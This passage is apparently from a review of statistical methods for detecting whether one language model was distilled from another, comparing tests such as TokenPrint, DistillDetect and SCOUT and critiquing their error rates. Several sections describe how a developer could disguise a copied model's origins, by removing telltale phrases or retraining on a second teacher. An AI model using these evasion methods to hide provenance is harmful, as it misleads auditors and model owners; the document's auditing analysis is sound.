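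The paper also proves that suitable DNA exists for any finite collection of models, and that a random projection will probably produce it. A random projection shortens a long list of numbers while roughly preserving distances between such lists. The researchers gave each model 600 prompts from six public benchmarks, converted the answers into embeddings, joined these end to end, and projected the result to 128 numbers.

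The test used 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face records as related and 83 random pairs assumed to be unrelated. A classifier using the DNA correctly labelled 92–93% of the held-out pairs, compared with 74% for one using PhyloLM's distances. The DNA classifier's accuracy fell to 83–87% for models that all used Qwen's tokenizer, which are harder to tell apart.

The researchers then used neighbour joining to build a tree from the DNA of 305 models from 153 organisations. Families such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 stayed together, and the tree roughly followed the order in which models appeared, from older designs such as Google's Flan-T5 to recent ones.

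They also report undocumented relationships. These come from the classifier's apparent mistakes, the pairs that it called related although Hugging Face recorded no link. The LLM DNA researchers checked these cases themselves and concluded that many were gaps in the records. They list 15 examples but report no confirmation from the developers or from another research group. In nine of the 15, both models are Alibaba's own Qwen models, so the names alone suggest a connection. Three others have no obvious link:

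- Falcon-7B-instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B
- a small coding model built on Qwen3 and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- the same coding model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b

The paper cites no document connecting any of these three pairs, and they may be errors. If researchers count false positives as discoveries, the test can hardly show that the method fails.

Two other cases have better support. The developers of Vicuna-7B v1.1 and Orca-2-13B say they started from Llama but do not give the version. The DNA places Vicuna among Llama's base models and Orca among its chat models. Yax and colleagues had already listed the first Llama as Vicuna's parent and the base version of Llama 2 as the parent of a smaller Orca 2. Their list supports the link to Llama in both cases, but not Orca's placement with the chat models.

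### Trees from overused phrases

Sam Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* (2025) builds family trees of models from the words and phrases they overuse, which he calls "slop". By default, the toolkit collects about 100 pieces of creative writing from each model and lists its most overused words, word pairs and three-word combinations. It then gives each model a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every term on that model's list. A standard biology program treats these as inherited traits and looks for the tree that requires the fewest changes in them.

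Parsimony can produce the wrong tree because the characters are not independent. Each model's list of phrases has a limited length, so adding one phrase pushes another out. A tendency to write breathless fantasy might also add a dozen phrases together, much as warm-bloodedness comes with a set of other traits.

*Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (Breunig, 2025) reports the toolkit's best-known result, Paech's conclusion that DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini for its synthetic training text. A new version of R1 had moved towards the Gemini models on the tree. Comparing two versions from the same developer rules out a long-standing DeepSeek habit as the cause of the move. But web text or a public dataset written by Gemini could have caused it, even if DeepSeek never prompted Gemini. The toolkit's documentation gives no error rate for such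 inferences.

Breunig also notes that many models now use the name "Elara" in fantasy stories, although it was once distinctive. He suspects that developers share datasets or generate new ones with the same models. Because the name is now so common, its use by two models is weak evidence that one was copied from the other.

The right baseline for a phrase is therefore how often other models use it. Paech and colleagues found in *Antislop* that some patterns are over 1,000 times more common in AI output than in human writing. Such a phrase may be good evidence that an AI wrote a text, but if every model overuses it, its likelihood ratio for distillation is close to 1. A developer who wanted to hide a student model's origins could also use the paper's training method, which removed 90% of these patterns without lowering scores in mathematics or creative writing.

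### Putting similarity on a scale

A similarity score means little without knowing what related and unrelated models normally score. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem. An AI judge rated how closely each model's answers resembled those of GPT-4o, from 1 to 5, and the paper treated a higher rating as a sign of more distillation. Llama-3.1-70B scored lowest at 3.63. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, just below an earlier version of GPT-4o at 4.24. The paper describes Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet it scored 4.05, below DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max.

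To validate the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data and found that its score rose with each pass. This shows that the judge can recognise answers a model was trained on, but not that it can recognise a student from its answers to new questions.

Their results for reasoning models include a better test, because DeepSeek's small models have a known teacher. On mathematics problems, the six students scored between 3.24 and 3.78 against R1 (the paper appears to have swapped two column headings here). R1 itself scored 4.68 against OpenAI's o1-preview, far more than any student scored against its real teacher. Lee and colleagues also compared two of the students with o1-preview:

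| Student | Score against R1, its teacher | Score against o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3.78 | 3.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3.77 | 3.65 |

The measure barely distinguishes the real teacher from another company's reasoning model, so its score for two models with no documented link is very weak evidence of distillation.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) provide the kind of scale that this measure lacks. They gave 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", to 32 models with public weights. For each prompt, they took the 20 tokens that a model ranked highest near its final layer. The similarity of two lists is the number of entries they share divided by the number of distinct entries across both, so two lists of 20 with 10 in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The researchers averaged this score over all the prompts and subtracted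 the overlap between lists for different prompts, which comes from shared vocabulary and common words.

| Documented relationship | Pairs | Average similarity | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Base model and a fine-tuned descendant | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes of model from one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
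| None on record | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The top two rows contain only three pairs each, so their order is uncertain. Still, models that had only learned from the same data were at least as similar as models that had inherited weights. The three same-data pairs all come from the Pythia family, whose members also share a developer and a training recipe, so the researchers checked models from other projects that had used the same public text collection, the Pile. Their similarity to Pythia was between 0.35 and 0.43 after correction, even when they came from another organisation or had a fundamentally different design. Pairs with no documented link scored 0.15 on the same measure.

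Two Pythia models already had a corrected similarity of 0.25 after less than 1% of training. At that point, the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts, so convergence on correct answers cannot explain the similarity. Models closer in ability tended to score as more similar, but members of the same family were still more alike after the researchers controlled for ability and size.

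An accused developer could therefore have a high score because it used the same public text as its accuser. The result also supports Yax and colleagues' explanation for their mixed branch. GPT-2 and OPT, two older models with no weights in common, had a raw TokenPrint similarity of 0.40, about the same as a base model and its fine-tuned descendant.

### Testing one suspected parent

Nikolić and colleagues choose control models for each case, so they don't need a universal scale. Suppose that, in their test for inherited weights, the suspect picks the same next token as its supposed parent on 300 of 1,000 prompts, and the same as the closest of ten controls on 240. A standard test for comparing proportions gives z = 3.0. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 800 tries.

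Making ten comparisons increases the chance of a false positive, so the researchers apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05. In this example, every p-value is at most 0.0013, so the suspect passes. When there are several possible parents, the procedure finds the model closest to the suspect among all the candidates and controls. If that model is a control, the procedure reports no parent. Otherwise, it tests whether the model is significantly closer than all the others.

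The correction accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. With 4,000 prompts instead of 1,000, a gap of three percentage points would be about as significant as the gap of six. But a model that merely shares some web text with the suspect could easily produce a gap of that size. The researchers acknowledge that they can't put a mathematical limit on such errors and have to measure them.

They did so on two collections from Hugging Face, one of models with 1–4 billion parameters and one of smaller models. As controls they used every pretrained model in the collection, without trying to match them to the suspect. The test found 80–90% of the real derivations, and 90–95% of the derivations it reported were correct.

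The figure of 90–95% depends on how many of the tested models had a parent among the candidates. If half did, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio between 9 and 19, which would raise a prior probability of 5% to between 32% and 50%. In the collection of smaller models, 383 of the 531 were derived from other models, which would make the ratio lower. The researchers also assumed that nobody had tried to disguise a model's origins.

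### From tree to descent

Neighbour joining returns a tree for any set of distances. Suppose four unrelated models, A to D, are all about 1 apart, with small differences that come from the choice of prompts:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| B | | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| C | | | 1.00 |

The program pairs A with B and C with D. The branch between the two pairs is only 0.03 long, while the branches leading to the individual models are between 0.47 and 0.50 long. A reader who looks only at the grouping will see two families where none exist. Biologists guard against this by redrawing the tree many times from random samples of the characters and counting how often each group reappears. Researchers could do the same for models by randomly sampling the prompts.

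Wu, Zhao and colleagues computed each model's "DNA" from two separate sets of prompts and found that the distances between models correlated at 0.78. The similarities are therefore fairly stable, but this is not enough to show that one model was copied from another, because shared training data would also produce stable similarities.

Biological trees usually place living species at the tips and extinct ancestors at the forks. Among AI models, the ancestor is often still available and included in the collection. Neighbour joining puts Mistral 7B at a tip beside its descendants, so the parent looks like their sibling.

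The direction of descent has to be inferred separately. For the tree of 305 models, the researchers put the root halfway along the longest path between any two models, which is reasonable if all lineages change at about the same speed. But they also conclude from the branch lengths that Qwen and Gemma evolved faster than Llama. If so, the root may be in the wrong place, and the apparent progress from older to newer models is less convincing. Release dates would be a better guide to the direction of descent.

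A tree also allows each model only one parent. Developers can merge models by combining their weights, and the collection of 305 includes at least one with "merge" in its name. A student has two sources when its weights come from one model and its training answers from another. In a hypothetical example, two students are built on Qwen and two on Llama, and in each pair one learned from R1 and the other from GPT-4o. A different base adds 0.6 to the distance between two students, and a different teacher adds 0.4.

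| Way of pairing the four students | Distances within the two pairs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.4 + 0.4 | 0.8 |
| By teacher | 0.6 + 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Neither in common | 1.0 + 1.0 | 2.0 |

Distances fit a tree exactly only if the two larger sums are equal. Here they are 1.2 and 2.0, so no tree fits exactly. Neighbour joining chooses the pairing with the smallest sum, which groups the students by base model, and the resulting tree doesn't show which students share a teacher. If the two figures were reversed, it would group the students by teacher and wouldn't show which share a base model.

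Biologists use networks for such cases. A split network would draw these four students at the corners of a box, with one pair of opposite sides separating them by base and the other separating them by teacher. It would show that two influences conflict, but an investigator would still need other evidence to tell which came from the base and which from the teacher, or whether a shared dataset caused either of them.

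Recovering known families is therefore poor evidence that these trees can detect distillation. Most of those families share weights, and weights seem to dominate the measurements. The DNA of DeepSeek's Qwen-based students places them near other Qwen models. TokenPrint gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B a similarity of 0.32 with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.29 with its actual base, but only 0.24 with its closest fellow student. The base model ranked first for one of the five students tested and second for the other four. When the researchers removed it from the candidates, the top match was always another model from the same developer.

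The TokenPrint researchers also looked for the teacher's influence directly, by measuring how often each of 13 models gave the same first token as DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of the students' real teacher. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which is not one of DeepSeek's students, agreed with it 86% of the time. The students agreed 77–85% of the time and did not stand out as a group (p = 0.13). But the student built on Llama agreed 79% of the time, compared with 69% for Llama itself. The researchers could detect this ten-point rise only because they knew which model the student had started from.

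## Tests that ask which model taught another

Tests that try to identify a model's teacher have to separate the teacher's influence from other causes of similarity. Researchers have tried choosing features that depend little on the base model, subtracting the behaviour of an earlier version, and training their own comparison models.

### Sentence patterns

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained student models by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on answers from one of five larger teacher models (two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2). They did this for seven tasks, such as summarising news stories and answering science questions, then tried to identify each student's teacher from the student's answers.

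Comparing the texts directly was almost useless for identifying the true teachers. Similarity scores averaged about 0.52 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probability a teacher gave to a text was no more reliable as a sign that its student had written it. Gemma gave a low probability to summaries written by its own student.

The researchers had more success with grammar. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "Wait a minute" becomes verb, article, noun. They found the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech in the teachers' answers, trained a classifier to recognise each teacher by them, and ran it on the students' answers. It was right 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that used sequences of actual words did worse on six of the seven tasks.

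An auditor can collect hundreds of answers from one suspect model, classify each one, and choose the teacher predicted most often. This helps if the classifier's mistakes are spread over several teachers. If the classifier regularly confuses students of the small Llama with students of the large one, more answers will only make the wrong result look more certain.

The classifier also has to name one of the five teachers, even if the real teacher is not among them. *Knowledge Distillation Detection* (2025) defends this kind of forced choice because it avoids having to set a similarity threshold. That is reasonable when the auditor already knows that one of the candidates taught the model, but disputes over copying are usually about whether any of them did.

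### The change since an earlier version

Rawat and colleagues' method, DistillDetect, compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself to measure how much closer it has moved to each possible teacher. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

The auditor sends the same public prompts to every candidate teacher. For each answer, the auditor then measures how probable the text is under the suspect S and under a reference model R, ideally one that no candidate has taught. If y is teacher T's answer to prompt x, the teacher's score is

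f(T, S) = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

where ℓ is a model's average loss per token, meaning the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in the answer. A positive score means that the suspect gives the teacher's answer a higher probability than the reference model does. The auditor averages the scores over all prompts and picks the teacher with the highest average. This example uses invented figures:

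| Candidate teacher | Reference model's loss | Suspect's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Both the suspect and the reference model give teacher B's answers a higher probability than teacher A's, perhaps because B writes simply. Compared with the reference model, though, the suspect has shifted more towards A. A score of 0.30 means that the suspect gives each token in A's answers about 35% more probability than the reference model does, on average.

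To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small students from four base models, using three teachers and two sets of mathematics prompts. They kept the 19 students that the training had improved. They also included Google's Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of the students, as a fourth candidate teacher. The table shows how often each method picked the right teacher.

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B students | Qwen3-8B students | GPT-OSS-120B students |
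|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Shared word sequences | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Similarity of meaning (embeddings) | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Probability under the student alone | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Change from the reference model | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plain similarity identified Llama as the teacher every time but never identified GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. That is worse than guessing, so something about the texts must have consistently favoured the wrong teachers. Subtracting the reference model removed the problem. The method also worked when the researchers trained students on mathematics and tested them with programming prompts.

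For each of the three teachers, the test identified the right one when the student had been trained on only 32 answers. A positive result therefore does not show that a developer copied on a large scale. A few dozen of a rival's answers in a fine-tuning set might be enough to produce one, whether or not the developer knew where they came from.

The choice of reference model matters more. For students built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and taught by GPT-OSS, the method was always right when the reference was another instruction-tuned Llama. It was always wrong when the reference was a Llama that had not been instruction-tuned. The measured change then included Meta's instruction tuning as well as anything learned from GPT-OSS.

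A reference that is too recent causes the opposite problem. Jang and colleagues tested DistillDetect on the twelve public models that other groups had made from DeepSeek's small students. With the original Qwen models as references, it traced all twelve to R1 on mathematics prompts, but it traced only three when DeepSeek's students were the references, because both models in each comparison had already learned from R1.

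Unusual instructions to the teacher can also disguise its style. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama answer in a special format, they identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers some of the student's answers as examples raised this to three.

In tests on publicly released models, the method correctly picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of DeepSeek's six small students and of s1.1-32B. But when the researchers gave it only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, it was wrong for all seven. R1's final answers average fewer than 300 words, while its full outputs run to several thousand, and the students had learned to begin with the reasoning. Many commercial models hide their reasoning or show only a summary. The test might still work on a rival's model trained on those summaries, because an auditor can see the same text.

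### When the true teacher is missing

An auditor who doesn't know whether any of the candidates taught the suspect needs a rule for when to name none of them. DistillDetect uses the margin, the difference between the highest average score and the second highest. The margin should be large if the true teacher is among the candidates and smaller if it isn't.

Rawat and colleagues tested this by removing the true teacher from the candidate pool, so that naming any model as the teacher would be a false positive. They tested each of the 19 students on two sets of prompts, with and without its teacher in the pool, which gave 76 decisions. The best single threshold, a margin of 0.067, got 85.5% of them right. They then applied it to the seven students of R1 made by other groups, and only 53.6% of the 28 decisions were correct. Random guessing would have averaged 50%.

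Setting the threshold from the other R1 students restored the accuracy to 92.9%. The margin depends much more on the teacher than on the student, so a threshold that suits one teacher may not suit another. To examine this, the researchers set the threshold once without students built on the same base model and once without any students of the same teacher. They accused a teacher only if both sets of prompts pointed to it and its margin was significantly above the threshold.

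| True teacher | Students traced correctly | False positives, new students | False positives, new teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Total | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

Llama ranked first for all seven of its students, but its lead was usually too small to cross the threshold, which shows why identification and detection are different problems.

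The last column is closest to a real dispute, where the auditor is unlikely to have a set of known students taught by the alleged source. Catching 13 of 19 students and wrongly accusing a teacher in 5 of 19 cases gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, which would raise a 5% prior to only 12%, little more than the common habit did in the earlier example. The figures for new students are better, but 19 cases without a false positive are compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 15%. The 19 students also share four base models and three teachers, so the trials are not fully independent.

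Removing the true teacher from the candidate pool tests whether the method will wrongly name another model as the teacher. It doesn't test convergence directly, because every model being traced in the experiment is still distilled. A direct test would need reasoning models that learned to check their work through reinforcement learning, without a teacher. If the method often matched such models to R1, removing R1 from the pool would not reveal the error.

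### What a tiny p-value rules out

Rawat and colleagues also counted how often the true teacher ranked first on individual prompts. The smallest p-value they report for the 19 students is 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹, or 0.25²⁰⁰, which is the probability that a random ranking of four candidates would put a given teacher first on 200 prompts in a row. For the seven students of R1, with ten candidates, the smallest value is 0.1²⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

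These figures rule out random ranking, which a developer accused of copying is unlikely to offer as a defence, but they do not rule out convergence. Suppose a suspect learned to reason without a teacher, and only one of four candidates shares its habit of writing long solutions and often reconsidering its steps. That candidate could rank first on all 200 prompts and produce the same p-value without having taught the suspect. More prompts would lower the p-value but would not solve this problem.

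*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) points out that proving what a model learned from by rejecting a null hypothesis requires knowing how the test statistic would behave if that hypothesis were true. In a dispute over distillation, the null hypothesis is that the suspect model learned the same skills in some other way, so the test needs scores from models that did.

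A very small p-value can point to the wrong teacher when the true teacher is not among the candidates. Jang and colleagues reran DistillDetect on students under this condition, and on one set of prompts, the lead of a candidate that had not taught the student had a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁸. This was despite the test comparing the lead with a threshold rather than with zero, and correcting for the number of candidates.

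*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) partly addresses the problem with a test for models that handle images as well as text. The test measures how strongly a candidate teacher favours the suspect's answers, then compares that score with the candidate's scores for answers from several independent models. This prevents easy questions, on which most models agree, from counting as evidence. How well the test handles convergence depends on whether the independent models were trained similarly to the suspect.

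### Calibrating against the other candidates

SCOUT, Jang and colleagues' own method, needs only current answers from the suspect and the candidates. It uses parts of speech, as Wadhwa and colleagues did, but compares the suspect's overall habits with each candidate's instead of classifying one answer at a time.

1. The auditor takes the first 2,000 characters of each answer, labels the parts of speech, and counts every sequence of three, four or five. Averaging a candidate's counts over all the prompts gives its profile.
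2. The auditor removes patterns that all the candidates use at similar rates. For each pattern, SCOUT divides the standard deviation of the candidates' rates by their mean and discards the lowest 15%.
3. For each prompt, the auditor measures the distance δ between the suspect's answer and each candidate's profile. A distance of 0 means that the patterns occur in the same proportions.
4. The auditor measures how far the other candidates' answers are from the same profile, and uses these distances to calibrate the suspect's score.

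The calibrated score is

Z(S, T) = average over prompts of [δ(S, T) − μ(T)] ÷ σ(T)

where μ(T) is the other candidates' average distance from T on that prompt, and σ(T) is the spread of their distances over all prompts. The lowest Z wins, provided its lead over the next candidate is large enough. Otherwise, SCOUT names nobody. A simplified example, again with invented figures, shows the effect of calibration:

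| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect's distance | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Other candidates' average distance | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Spread | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Calibrated score, Z | −1.0 | +0.2 |

The suspect model is closer to B than to A, but so are the other models. Compared with them, the suspect is unusually close only to A. This calibration follows the same reasoning as the likelihood ratio.

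The researchers tested SCOUT on the twelve later descendants of DeepSeek's students, with R1 among ten candidates. The table shows how many of them each method traced to R1 on two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of everyday requests.

| Method | Mathematics 1 | Mathematics 2 | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DistillDetect, original base as reference | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
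| DistillDetect, R1's student as reference | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

SCOUT also traced DeepSeek's two students to R1 and matched the two original Qwen models to other candidates. The Qwen models are the only ones in the panel that had not learned from R1, and neither had DeepSeek's training in long reasoning. The panel contains no independently trained reasoning model, so the result shows that R1's influence survives further training but provides little evidence about convergence.

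Resemblance may grow without further copying. On the first set of mathematics prompts, seven of the twelve descendants resembled R1 more, relative to the other candidates, than DeepSeek's own students did. At most two of the seven had trained on more of R1's answers. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened habits that the others had already inherited. On the second set, however, only three descendants showed this pattern.

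For the test with the true teacher removed, the researchers trained 19 students on mathematics and another 19 on conversation. SCOUT correctly traced 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students, with no false positives in either group. When the researchers reran DistillDetect on the mathematics students, it traced 11 and produced three false positives with new students and ten with new teachers, more than its developers had reported. Catching 18 of 19 with no false positives is a strong result, but with so few cases the likelihood ratio could be as low as about 6.5, which would raise a prior probability of 5% to 25%.

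Whether SCOUT makes false accusations also depends on how many common patterns the auditor discards. With 10% or 15% discarded, it made none in any group. With 25% discarded, it wrongly accused a teacher for 13 of the 19 mathematics students when the threshold came from students of other base models, and for all 19 when the threshold came from students of other teachers. With 50% discarded, it again made none. The researchers describe 10–15% as a stable range and used 15% throughout. But it is hard to explain why false accusations would appear at 25% and disappear at 50%. The evidence for the stable range also comes from the same students as the main results, so a new set of students would be a better test.

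Jang and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Answer length alone did not reliably identify the teachers, and students still moved towards the right teacher when all three teachers used the same settings for choosing tokens. Llama's ten most distinctive patterns all come from headings such as "## Step 2:", and Qwen3-8B's all come from variants of "let me". Because each set of ten reflects a single habit, it amounts to roughly one piece of evidence. Another developer's model could also easily use numbered steps or "let me" without the developer having copied anyone.

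Jang and colleagues prove that calibration, which adjusts each candidate's score in the same way for every suspect, can correct for a candidate that resembles models in general. It generally can't correct for a special likeness between one suspect and one candidate. Distillation produces that kind of likeness, but so can shared training data or similar rewards.

### Close relatives and later training

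The candidate pool affects the answer even when the true teacher is in it. For each of seven known students of R1, Jang and colleagues added the other six to the original ten candidates. SCOUT had picked R1 for all seven students with the original pool, but it did so for only one with the larger pool. The part-of-speech classifier and two AI judges also picked R1 for one student each with the larger pool.

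A student often resembles a fellow student more than their teacher, perhaps because both are smaller models that imitate the teacher imperfectly in similar ways. An auditor who included s1.1-32B among the candidates could therefore conclude that it had taught one of DeepSeek's models, when both had learned from R1. DistillDetect still picked R1 for six of the seven students because the auditor could supply each student's original base model, which was more useful here than a better comparison of the students' current text.

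Later training can hide a student's earlier teacher altogether. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned 18 students a second time, using 800 answers from a different teacher. They tried both alternative teachers for each student, for a total of 36 trials. After 40 of the 800 answers (5%), SCOUT named the new teacher in 16 trials. After 200 answers (25%), it did so in all 36. It did not switch to another teacher for any student that continued training with its first one.

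Naming the new teacher was correct, since it had also taught the student. To check whether the first teacher was still detectable, the researchers ran another 18 trials with the second teacher removed from the candidate pool. SCOUT found the first teacher every time after 2% of the second round, but by the end of the round it did so in only six of the 18 trials, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

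A developer could use this to hide distillation, not necessarily at the expense of accuracy. Switching teachers raised median accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by about 14 percentage points when the second teacher's students were generally at least as accurate as the first's, and lowered it by 11 to 14 points when they were less accurate. A company with a capable model could therefore fine-tune a new one on a rival's answers, then on its own model's answers. The experiment used small student models and about 1,000 answers in the first round, so a model trained on hundreds of thousands of answers in that round might keep more of its first teacher's habits.

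There is also a limit that no better test of this kind can overcome. Suppose a model has one of two possible training histories, each equally likely. Jang and colleagues show that a test using only current answers can be right at most

(1 + TV) ÷ 2

of the time, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two histories give to any set of possible answers. If TV is 0.2, the best possible test is right 60% of the time. If the histories lead to identical behaviour, TV is 0 and no test can beat a coin toss. A model that converged completely on a rival's behaviour would be indistinguishable from a copy, though the differences found between separately trained models make complete convergence unlikely.

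### Training models that did not copy

In *Poster*, a short preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) estimate how a model would behave if it had not learned from the teacher. They train shadow models to stand in for the suspect under each hypothesis. Distilled shadows learn from the teacher's written reasoning, while independent shadows learn from reference answers to the same kinds of question and never see the teacher's output. Both groups start from the same base model and follow the same procedure.

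The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the base model was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers trained 50 shadow models of each kind, each on a random half of 500 questions. They measured how well each shadow model predicted the teacher's reasoning, using measures such as the average log-probability it assigned to the teacher's tokens.

For each question i, the distilled shadows have an average score and a spread, and so do the independent ones. Treating both sets as bell curves, the researchers calculate how much more probable a suspect's score g is under the first than under the second, and add up the logarithms over all the questions:

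Λ = Σ log [P(gᵢ | distilled) ÷ P(gᵢ | independent)]

This is a likelihood ratio in the sense used earlier, with both parts measured from trained models. Adding the logarithms assumes that the questions are independent, which they are not, so Λ itself would greatly overstate the evidence. The researchers avoid this by comparing the suspect's total with the totals of the independent shadows:

p = (1 + number of independent shadows scoring at least as high as the suspect) ÷ (number of independent shadows + 1)

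With 50 independent shadows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. This is far larger than 10⁻¹²¹ but more useful, because it estimates how often a model trained without the teacher would match the teacher so closely.

On single questions, the scores barely separated the groups, with an accuracy measure of at most 0.67 on the same scale of 0.5 to 1. Over all the questions, the groups' scores did not overlap, and the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent ones. If its true detection rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is 2%, its likelihood ratio is 50, and a positive result would raise a 5% prior probability of distillation to 72%.

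Of the tests covered here, this one has the null hypothesis that best accounts for convergence. Any likeness that comes from the base model, the subject matter or the training procedure should appear in both groups of shadow models, so it will not count as evidence of copying. Estimating how much a suspect model would have changed without copying requires an independently trained model, because comparison with a reference model can show only how much the suspect did change.

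The study's independent shadows still make the test easy. They were trained on reference answers and the distilled shadows on worked reasoning, so the groups differ in the kind of training text as well as its source. A suspect that had learned to reason from another teacher, or through reinforcement learning, might fall closer to the distilled group. Auditors investigating a reasoning model would therefore need independent shadows trained to reason in those ways. Chen and Du's design allows for this, but they have not tried it.

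The researchers point out three other limits. Training many shadows of a leading commercial model would be very expensive. The test assumes the auditor's questions are among those the suspect trained on, so in practice the teacher's owner would have to find the right queries in its logs. And the shadows must be trained the same way as the suspect, but a rival's training methods are usually secret. The study also covers only one main pairing of teacher and base model.

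Paraphrasing the teacher's text weakened the signal but didn't remove it. In a smaller version of the test, with 20 shadows of each kind, suspects trained on paraphrases moved into the gap between the groups. They moved further when another model wrote the paraphrases than when the teacher did, but the test still flagged them all. Training the distilled shadows on paraphrases as well restored a clear separation.

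### Three cases with a possible shared source

Rawat and colleagues also applied DistillDetect to three well-known models whose teachers, if any, are undocumented. They describe the results as preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

| Suspect | Developer | Reference model | Closest candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 |
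| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |

The evidence is strongest for QwQ-32B. Alibaba released the preview version in November 2024 and the final one in March 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in between. R1 had a clear lead over the other candidates on both sets of prompts. Because the reference is a recent model from the same series, habits that Alibaba's models already had cannot explain the result. But the comparison does not control for changes between the two versions. If Alibaba added more reinforcement learning in those months, its model could have become more like R1 without learning from it. If Alibaba did use R1's answers, DeepSeek's licence allowed it.

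The case of DeepSeek-R1 is weaker because its reference model is much smaller and older. The comparison therefore includes nearly everything DeepSeek did to teach R1 to reason, and that training would make R1 more similar to any model that writes out its reasoning. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview are both reasoning models, so convergence could produce the same ranking as copying. Rawat and colleagues' separate test of unusual characters also points to o1, but R1 could have picked up even a real trace of o1 from the web pages that DeepSeek says contained OpenAI's answers.

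The researchers do not conclude that OpenAI distilled DeepSeek's model, although the ranking for GPT-OSS could be read that way. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and is a very poor reference for a modern reasoning model. They also suggest that GPT-OSS, R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview may all carry some influence from o1. GPT-OSS would then resemble R1 because they had a common source, even if neither had learned from the other.

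o1 itself ranked low, although one would expect it to rank highest if it were that source. Rawat and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI not releasing o1's full reasoning, which meant the auditor could compare GPT-OSS only with o1's summaries. R1's reasoning, by contrast, is public. OpenAI has o1's full reasoning and could have used it to train GPT-OSS. R1 would then be the closest available match for a source that the auditor could not see, much as two manuscripts can share mistakes from a lost copy.

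QwQ-32B might likewise have become more like R1 if Alibaba had trained it on text influenced by o1. Each case therefore has at least three possible explanations: direct teaching, a shared source, and separate training that led to similar reasoning. DistillDetect gives the similar model a high score under all three.

To tell whether GPT-OSS learned from R1 or both learned from a common source, an auditor would look for habits that R1 has and o1 lacks. If GPT-OSS had several of these habits and independently trained reasoning models did not, R1 would be the more likely teacher. If GPT-OSS shared only the habits that R1 has in common with o1, a common source would be more likely. Outsiders cannot make this comparison while o1's reasoning is hidden. OpenAI could, but it developed GPT-OSS and is one of DeepSeek's accusers, so others would need access to that reasoning to check its findings.

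## Models that give another model's name, and the dispute over Kimi K3

Anyone can ask a chatbot who made it, and some reply with the name of a rival's product. Politicians now cite such replies as proof of copying. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, cited one against Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, saying that Kimi thinks it is Claude.

### How a model gets its name wrong

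A language model cannot look up its own history. It answers "Who are you?" like any other question, by producing likely text, so its developer has to make the right name likely. Developers usually include fine-tuning examples in which the model gives its name. The operator of a chat service can also state the name in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. If there are too few examples and the system prompt doesn't state the name, another name may be more likely.

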